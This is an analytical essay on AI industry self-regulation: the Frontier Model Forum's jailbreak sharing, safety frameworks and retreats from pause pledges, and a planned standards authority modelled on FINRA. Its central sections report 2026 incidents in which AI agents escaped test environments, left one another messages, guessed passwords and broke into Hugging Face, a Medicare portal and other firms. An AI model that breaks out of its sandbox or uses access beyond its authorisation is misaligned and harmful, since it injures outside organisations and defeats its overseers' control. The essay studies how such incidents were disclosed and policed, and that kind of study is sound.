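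The forum also funds research, which it can do without power over anyone. Its founding members and several philanthropic donors created a $12 million AI Safety Fund, which awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a test of 322 practical virology questions that developers can use to check whether a model could help someone work with dangerous viruses. A developer that runs this test on every new model has changed its routine practice. But developers need such tests to apply their own safety policies, so they might have paid for them without a forum.

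### What members tell one another

At first, the Frontier Model Forum mostly spread news that was already public. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI had published reports on attackers. The forum made sure the right researchers at other companies heard about them. Members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what they could share in confidence, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

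All six members signed the voluntary agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data; threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to break into a model; and capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to act without supervision.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The forum lists nine permitted uses, including developing better safeguards, safety tests and plans for responding to incidents. This limit makes it less risky for a company to describe a weakness, because its rivals aren't allowed to use the information to improve their products in other ways. The limit would be difficult to enforce, though, because engineers can't forget what they have read.

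In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also reported that the forum had used shared material to write guidance and build test data for requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. If the account is accurate, the agreement has changed routine practice.

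Outsiders have only the members' word for this. The forum hasn't published the agreement, the number of reports, the share each company sends, or what happens to a member that sends nothing, so outsiders couldn't tell if one or two companies supplied nearly all of the reports. In the US government's cyber scheme, inspectors could at least count the contributors, and they found very few.

A later project, the Frontier Model Forum's rating scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, will be easier to judge. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes that assessors score the severity of each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December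 2026. The scale is only a proposal so far, but it would change practice if companies used it to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

### Do members share most when it also pays?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers in violation of the developer's terms of service. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The timing is consistent with the report, since the forum's *Publications* page lists a brief on distillation from 23 February, and all three companies published complaints about copying that month.

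Meserole argues that this work matters for safety because a copied model acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If its makers release it openly, criminals can use it and no company can stop them. That concern is reasonable, but the American companies also lose customers to copied models, so it is unclear from this argument which motive brought them together.

Sharing this kind of information also benefits the sender. Suppose OpenAI catches a Chinese laboratory copying its model and closes the laboratory's accounts. If the laboratory moves to Anthropic's model, it will still end up with a product that competes with OpenAI's. OpenAI therefore has a selfish reason to warn Anthropic, so that Anthropic closes the laboratory's accounts too. A company gets no such benefit from telling its rivals about its own near miss.

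Still, this is a single case, and journalists may be more likely to pursue a story about Chinese competition than one about jailbreaks. Profit alone also doesn't explain what members share. They say they share jailbreaks too, even though a company that reports one admits that its safeguards failed and earns little if a rival fixes the same problem.

A better explanation may be that members share information most readily when someone outside the forum is to blame. Outsiders are to blame for copying and usually for jailbreaks, as they were for the terrorist videos that technology companies reported through GIFCT. When a developer's own agent breaks into another company's systems, there is no outside culprit, and the agreement has no separate category for such incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the 2026 incidents from AI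 companies, the firms the agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. Forum members may have warned one another privately first, but only the forum's own figures could show that.

### Safety frameworks before and after Seoul

The clearest change since 2023 is in written policy. AI developers have begun publishing safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.

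At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Only three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already released a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to the 2025 version of METR's report.

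The Seoul text set the February 2025 AI summit in France as its deadline. Ten months later, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The commitments provide for no formal penalties, so none of the eight signatories faced one.

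Did the forum make a difference? In May 2024, three of its six members had a framework, and by December 2025 all six did. Among the other fourteen signatories, the number rose from none to six, or 43 per cent. The before-and-after comparison in the first section therefore gives

$$(100 - 50) - (43 - 0) = 7 \text{ points}.$$

This small figure understates the contrast, because half the members already had a framework and their share couldn't rise by more than 50 points. All three members without a framework wrote one, whereas fewer than half of the other companies did. But Amazon and Meta joined the forum in the same week that they signed the Seoul commitments, so nobody can separate the two effects for them. Microsoft, however, had belonged to the forum for ten months without publishing a framework, and published one only after signing at Seoul. Its timing suggests that the public commitments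 mattered more than membership, though one company can't settle the question.

The forum may have had more influence on what the frameworks contain. METR checked each framework for nine elements, and this table shows its counts separately for forum members and the other six companies.

| Element of the framework | Forum members (of 6) | Other companies (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 6 | 6 |
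| Oversight inside or outside the company | 6 | 6 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 6 | 6 |
| Protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 6 | 5 |
| Capability levels that trigger safeguards | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 6 | 1 |

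Forum members' frameworks contain 53 of a possible 54 elements, and non-members' contain 36. The comparison favors members because METR drew its list of elements from the first three frameworks, all of which came from members. Excluding those three, the frameworks from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still contain 26 of a possible 27 elements, so they are closer to the first three than most non-members' frameworks are.

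The forum could have caused this similarity. It published a brief on the components of a framework in November 2024 and another on thresholds in February 2025, in time for companies that were still writing their frameworks. But companies could also have copied from the first three frameworks, which METR had excerpted in August 2024. G42, an Emirati company outside the forum, included all nine elements. Large companies also have more staff to write long policies. Copying and staffing could therefore explain much of the similarity.

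The forum's claim that it played a key role in pioneering these frameworks seems overstated. It had no executive director when Anthropic published the first framework, and its earliest brief on the subject came after all three pioneers had published theirs. More plausibly, the forum helped later companies follow the pioneers.

METR's counts are evidence of written policies, but not of whether engineers follow them. The law also makes it harder to attribute later changes in practice to voluntary commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and a European code of practice contains similar measures. Similarly, laws came to cover most of what the chemical industry's programme had asked members to do voluntarily.

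### Do companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure whether companies' conduct matched the eight White House commitments of 2023. It scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent.

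That last figure contrasts with METR's comparison, in which 11 of the 12 frameworks contain provisions on protecting weights. The two studies cover different companies and dates, but together they suggest that companies are much more willing to write about security than to give evidence of it. Withholding some of that evidence may be sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. A low score therefore shows only that outsiders can't confirm whether the company has kept its promise.

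The scores also can't show what the commitments achieved. A company that scored 52 per cent might have scored the same before it made any commitments, and Wang and colleagues didn't compare the 16 companies with firms that had made none. Some of the disclosed conduct, such as testing models before release, is routine practice, but its cause is unknown.

The AI Safety Index, published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, has a broader scope. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", so the publisher is hardly neutral, although a panel of reviewers gives the grades. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the panel graded nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, using both public data and information supplied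 by the companies.

Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports these scores and cautions that they don't certify how safely any model performs in use. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI had published a framework with six of METR's nine elements, so having a written policy evidently did little for its grade.

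In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the top four companies, including Meta, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and the other five do not. The forum admits only companies with a safety record, so its members should have better grades whether or not it improves them. Changes over time are better evidence, but the latest ones don't show much. Meta rose from sixth to fourth two years after joining, but one of those two places came from xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. According to the index, OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. That is a change in routine practice, but the forum isn't known to have asked for it.

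Scores based on public documents cover only what companies disclose, but in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine more. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. This is the best evidence of routine practice in the record, because an outsider tested working systems and found faults. However, it covers only one company, and only the systems that company opened. Anthropic also arranged it directly with METR, so it shows what a willing developer can do without a forum's inspectors.

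### The retreat from promises to pause

The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to stop work when safeguards aren't ready. In METR's December 2025 comparison, eight of the twelve frameworks, including those of five forum members, contained conditions for halting development. Seven months later, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

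OpenAI had loosened its policy the year before. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI's reason was that such a release would raise the danger to the world anyway, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. To lower them, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a model, announce the change publicly, judge that the change won't add meaningfully to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

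Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had committed it to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Under the new version, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

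Both companies have a point. In the six-firm example, a firm that installs the safety control alone loses 4 a year, and its rivals don't change their behavior. A promise to bear that loss indefinitely was never very credible, and a company may be more honest if it admits this before the promise is tested.

The reviewers, however, accused the companies of "moving the goalposts" and said that the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Their criticism is strongest for cases in which pausing would set a company back. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on. If the promise lapses then, it mainly covers cases in which the company would lose little by pausing. Both revisions change written policy, but outsiders can also learn from them how each company expects to behave when safety measures would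 put it at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's clause could also spread bad practice. If a developer outside the forum released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards to slightly above that level, and a third company with a similar clause could then do the same. Both would still be more careful than the first developer, as their policies require, but that developer's safeguards would have determined how far they lowered theirs.

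Anthropic's revision also added regular public reports on the risks of its models, and METR reviewed part of the February 2026 report. Outsiders can therefore learn more about what Anthropic is doing, but they have less assurance about what it would refuse to do. If the reports are candid, this trade-off is not obviously bad, though they can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

Some AI companies have also given up restraints on military work that some of their rivals had never accepted. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but that between 2024 and 2026 they gradually joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Government demand may explain this change just as well as competition does.

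The forum could in principle have arranged a joint pause, which would have been better than one developer pausing alone or none pausing. Five of its six members had written down conditions for halting development, so they were close to a common position. Each could have promised to pause if the others did. That would have removed much of the fear of falling behind, although xAI and the Chinese developers would have remained outside the agreement. None of the titles on the forum's list of publications up to July 2026 suggests that it drew up such a promise. Members would also have needed a way to check that the others had stopped, and the forum has no inspectors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their planned standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

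## What moved AI developers to disclose incidents in 2026?

By the end of July 2026, AI agents from four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members had broken into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The members had agreed 16 months earlier to share safety information with one another, so these incidents are a good test of whether the developers have a common norm for handling incidents and what leads them to disclose one.

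### Five cases

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible and had been looking for the answers to a test.

Anthropic then searched its records and reported on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that in May its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The fifth case is OpenAI's breach of the health statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health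 insurance scheme.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Those affected heard | Public heard | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | The victim |
| Anthropic and three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July, though one was hard to reach | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta and one company | Undisclosed | By the end of July | Undisclosed | 5 August | The press |
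| Google and three companies | May | By the end of July | Undisclosed | 18 September | The press |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 24 September | The Australian government |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) give the most precise dates, along with the government e-mails about the Medicare breach described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It is less certain when Meta and Google learned of their incidents. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, said it told all the affected laboratories in late July, but Meta or Google could have known earlier.

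| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling those affected | Discovery to the developer's or government's public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic | 12 weeks or more for the earliest breach | 3 days | 6 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | About a week, or longer |
| Google | Up to 13 weeks | Unknown | About 7 weeks, or longer |
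| OpenAI and Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | About 6 weeks |

Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice its first breach, but only six days to publish its findings. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. A company is unlikely to come across failures that rare unless it looks for them, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

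In the Medicare case, the delay continued after OpenAI discovered the breach. Its security team had a record of it by 12 August. SAFE's proposed limit of four business days would have run out on 18 August, 23 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice. Altman may not have known about the breach yet.

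The Australian government was slow too. Staff didn't see OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything until both sides agreed. The government was therefore partly responsible for the two weeks between OpenAI's notice and the public announcement.

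### When does a developer know?

OpenAI's delay in the Hugging Face case was one day only if counted from 20 July, when it connected the attack with its own agents. In late May an internal team had already noticed an agent reaching the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents in a security test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It made repairs and resumed testing two days later.

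The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, about six weeks after the first of these signs and two weeks after the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

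With a working norm of reporting near misses, OpenAI could have warned other developers in June that agents were getting out of test environments. But the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that agents had been leaving one another messages, or understand why it mattered, so they had no warning to give a forum.

OpenAI says it has since clarified when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff follow them, these rules could do more for incident reporting than an external deadline, because a company can only report what its staff have passed on.

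### How one disclosure led to the next

OpenAI quickly admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, but this is weak evidence of a disclosure norm because the company couldn't expect to stay anonymous. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had obtained. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attacker had used them.

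Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and gives that announcement as the reason. It had more freedom over whether to disclose, because none of the organisations it was able to reach had complained. It could have told its victims privately and said nothing in public. Instead it published, praised OpenAI for doing the same, and urged other laboratories to search their records. Its praise for a rival that had admitted a failure is some evidence that a norm was forming.

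Reputation probably mattered too. Anthropic pointed out that it had found the breaches itself, and that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. Anthropic also distinguished its case from OpenAI's, describing its own as mainly an operational failure. Once it had told Irregular and the victims, it also had to expect a leak.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other affected laboratories, which were Anthropic's competitors, before the end of the month. The same kind of mistake in setting up Irregular's tests had given Claude internet access in April and Gemini in May. If somebody had noticed in April and alerted Irregular's other customers, Google might have avoided its breaches. United similarly did not share its warning about the approach to Dulles with other airlines.

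Meta and Google spoke only after journalists had the story. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who said that Meta's model had changed the victim's internal systems. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that Meta confirmed the incident and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. NPR (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't give more details and that its statement came on the day it announced a new coding agent. If Meta first learned of the incident from Irregular, it had had little more than a week to investigate, though the timing of its statement still looks convenient.

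Lack of time is a weaker explanation for Google's silence. Google waited about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, while three competitors acknowledged similar incidents. It said it didn't need to make an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped itself in each case. But Gemini had already guessed a password and entered a stranger's system. SAFE's draft would require a report of such a case even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

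Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that Google had made sure the three companies were aware, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, and a spokesperson said it had notified the authorities. So OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accepted that a developer should tell its victims, but they disagreed about telling the public. The Medicare case suggests that there was no agreed deadline even for telling victims.

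The disclosures also differed in depth. OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a further 91 pages. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives had publicly demanded more detail, but OpenAI had already promised some in its first statement. Their demands may have affected how much OpenAI published, but probably not whether it published at all. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the two outside groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and June, which are the most useful evidence for anyone trying to improve incident reporting.

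OpenAI also found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Hugging Face's decision to publish therefore gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to search their old records, which helped bring out most of the other cases.

### Did a forum play any part?

Journalists prompted two of the five public disclosures, and a victim, a rival's example and a government each prompted one. There is no documented case of an industry forum prompting a disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic describe in some detail how they discovered and handled their incidents, and neither mentions a forum.

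The Frontier Model Forum may still have been useful, since its members could have exchanged warnings privately. The table would omit any incident that such a warning prevented, so its five failures can't show how often sharing works.

The forum had little chance to give an earlier warning about the Irregular tests, because Anthropic identified its breaches on 24 July and told Irregular three days later. The incident with OpenAI's agents is better evidence of whether the forum works, because weeks passed between the first signs and the attack. Anthropic says it started looking for similar incidents because of OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. Any private warning OpenAI sent before then evidently wasn't enough to make Anthropic search. OpenAI most likely sent none, since its own security leaders hadn't understood the problem.

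### A pledge that spread between rivals

In September one safety commitment did spread from one developer to another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI development to slow down. He committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company instead of visiting after something went wrong. Altman agreed with the call for a slowdown and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call for a slowdown.

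OpenAI already accepted much of Amodei's argument, so persuasion doesn't explain this very well. In August it had written that it would pace its models' capabilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. It had also paused some training and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Outside scrutiny wasn't a new idea to OpenAI either, since it had just let METR and Redwood investigate its agents.

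Altman added a specific promise, in the form his rival had given it. His motive was probably social influence, although the promise looks like emulation. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have looked bad if it had refused a check that Anthropic had accepted. The exchange was also public, whereas Checkel expects persuasion to work best in private. Still, Altman may have found Amodei's case for embedded evaluators convincing, which can't be determined from a public statement. The evidence for persuasion would be stronger if OpenAI kept its evaluators after Anthropic had dropped its own.

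The pledges are only promises, the first of the four levels of change. They would become routine practice if the evaluators could follow ordinary training runs and report what they saw. Evaluators with that access might have noticed the trouble at OpenAI in May, as the General Electric engineers noticed the operators sleeping at Peach Bottom. METR and Redwood arrived only after the damage was done and could examine only one week.

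AI company employees had called for a slower pace before either chief executive made his pledge. In late July, more than 1,100 of them, from several firms, signed a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to ThePrint. They may have appealed to the government because they believed that any company slowing down alone would fall behind its competitors.

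The petition may have influenced Amodei and Altman, who both need to keep researchers that their rivals would hire. If so, social influence came from the companies' own staff as well as from competitors. But the petition and the essay could also have been separate responses to the same run of breaches. The petition didn't ask for embedded evaluators, so it can't explain why the two companies chose that measure. Anthropic reported its fourth breach after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that staff can push a company towards openness.

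### Incidents that the reporting laws missed

California and the European Union already had rules on reporting AI incidents, but these rules explain little of what the public learned. California officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI used it only internally, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out.

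GovAI recommends seven changes to reporting rules, and the 2026 cases show why most of them matter:

- Cover near misses, such as the signs OpenAI saw in May and June.
- Cover training, testing and internal use, where the year's main incidents happened.
- Require independent investigations of serious cases, so that a developer can't choose which week outsiders examine.
- Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face went public without knowing who had attacked it.
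- Specify which records developers must keep. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of billions of runs.
- Try out safe harbours that reward early, candid reports.
- Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and see that the whole industry learns from the failure.

The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing of near misses, and a legal duty to report them would carry a real risk of lawyers vetting every alert. But voluntary reporting didn't produce a public warning in May or June. A legal duty might have given the staff on call a reason to take the 27 June alert to somebody more senior, though it couldn't have made them understand the alert.

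Some American politicians also wanted firmer rules. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected "misconfigurations" as an excuse and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

### Australia plans a law

Australia reacted more strongly to a breach that its government described as minor. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up a review led by his department, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. These include considering compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of AI systems that misbehave or break into computers. The same day, the government announced it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia.

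Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks, keep up with new standards, and notify the government of incidents "rapidly". A new regulator could impose significant penalties. Unlike a forum's rules, which a developer can escape by resigning, these duties would apply for as long as the developer did business in Australia.

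None of this applies to the breach that prompted it. OpenAI's agent broke no existing Australian law, according to Head Topics, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is also considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Such an offence would give companies a stronger reason to control their agents, but it would also give them a reason not to disclose failures.

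American aviation dealt with this conflict by waiving penalties for pilots who reported their mistakes promptly. Australia may do something similar. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting how the government could use voluntary disclosures against a company, and the review proposed exploring comparable protections. But the announcement of the law didn't mention such protections, and Piper Alderman lists them among the open questions.

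The government also has to decide what counts as an incident and when the reporting period starts. If the period starts only when the company has confirmed the facts, OpenAI could argue that its e-mail of 10 September was on time.

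## What powers will the new AI standards bodies have?

While Australia plans to regulate incident reporting by law, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want an industry body to set the rules. Their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI copies FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body. But FINRA can put a broker out of business only because a law lets it. The three companies have no such law, and the plan described in the press in September 2026 doesn't include details of a substitute.

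### How the plan came about

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private AI regulator, according to a Chinese account of The Information's reporting (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new controls. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

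The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun discussing the body before Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down.

This history makes it harder to tell whether the authority is responsible for what its founders do next, because companies that asked for a regulator probably intended to meet some common standard anyway. They also had little to fear from Washington, since President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". In Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment, the threat of intervention kept the self-regulator strict. Here, that threat would have to come from California, Europe or Australia.

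### What the authority would do

The working group has discussed four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- approving independent auditors.

The third task would give the authority a say in how companies interpret their own safety frameworks. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it had to explain the change to the public but didn't need anyone's agreement. Under a common standard, it would at least have had to defend the change to OpenAI and Google, though they might have welcomed it, since both had weakened similar promises.

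The group hasn't settled whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. These tests need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times reported that Demis Hassabis, whose July proposal gave the companies the idea, expected most of the money to come from industry. If three founders paid equal shares, each could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget.

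Membership is just as uncertain. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably not be assessed in the first round. The authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the authority would choose. Without Meta, the founding group would lack one of the four developers whose agents are known to have broken into other organisations.

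Possible leaders include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. The people under discussion for scientific adviser are Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano would bring unusual expertise, but he would be helping to set standards for a company he also helps to govern. The group hadn't formally approached everyone on the list, so the list is better evidence of the kind of leader the founders want than of who will run the authority.

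No published account gives the authority's voting rule or its penalties. The authority has three founders, so under majority voting OpenAI and Google, for example, could impose a reporting deadline on Anthropic. If votes had to be unanimous, any one of the three could block the deadline.

One news aggregator claimed that the authority opened in October, ahead of the founders' schedule, but neither the companies nor a major news outlet appears to have confirmed this. In early December, the companies reportedly chose the Frontier Model Forum to coordinate their work on a separate agreement with the White House, which is weak evidence that the new authority was not yet running.

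### Where FINRA gets its power

In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges to form self-regulatory associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered under the act the following year. It became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

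Brokers could at first choose whether to join NASD. But the act let it forbid its members to give nonmembers the discounts that brokers gave one another. A firm that stayed out had to trade at the same prices as the general public, which made it hard to compete. In 1983 Congress required nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join.

FINRA now writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, and the SEC has to approve most of those rules before they take effect. FINRA can inspect a firm's books and fine, suspend or expel the firm. It can also bar individuals from the industry. In 2021, for example, it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

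Members of a voluntary forum can leave rather than accept a penalty, which limits how large its penalties can be. Compulsory membership largely removes that limit. A broker that leaves FINRA must stop dealing with the public, so it will pay any fine smaller than the value of that business.

An AI developer could resign from the new authority and keep selling its models the next day. The authority would resemble FINRA in its tasks and funding, but its hold over members would be much closer to that of the Frontier Model Forum. Stan also reports that the authority would have no government oversight, whereas the SEC can overrule FINRA.

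SEC oversight supports FINRA but also limits it. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought a private body probably couldn't use that much government power without a government agency checking the decision first. So even if Congress gave the AI authority the power to shut a developer out of the market, a federal agency would probably have to review each expulsion before it took effect.

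The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) of 1939 is a more useful precedent for the founders of an AI authority than its successor, FINRA, is today, because NASD attracted members before the law required anyone to join. An AI authority could try something similar if large customers or insurers demanded its certificate. But Congress had permitted NASD members to treat nonmembers worse, and AI developers who agreed among themselves to do so might face an antitrust suit.

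### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

NASD also ran the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it. They earned the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s they quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar, so competition should often have pushed the spread down to one eighth, or 12.5 cents.

The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as 1/8 or 3/8. If every price is a multiple of a quarter, the spread can't be less than 25 cents. Someone who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would lose $250 to a 25-cent spread, compared with $125 if the spread were an eighth of a dollar.

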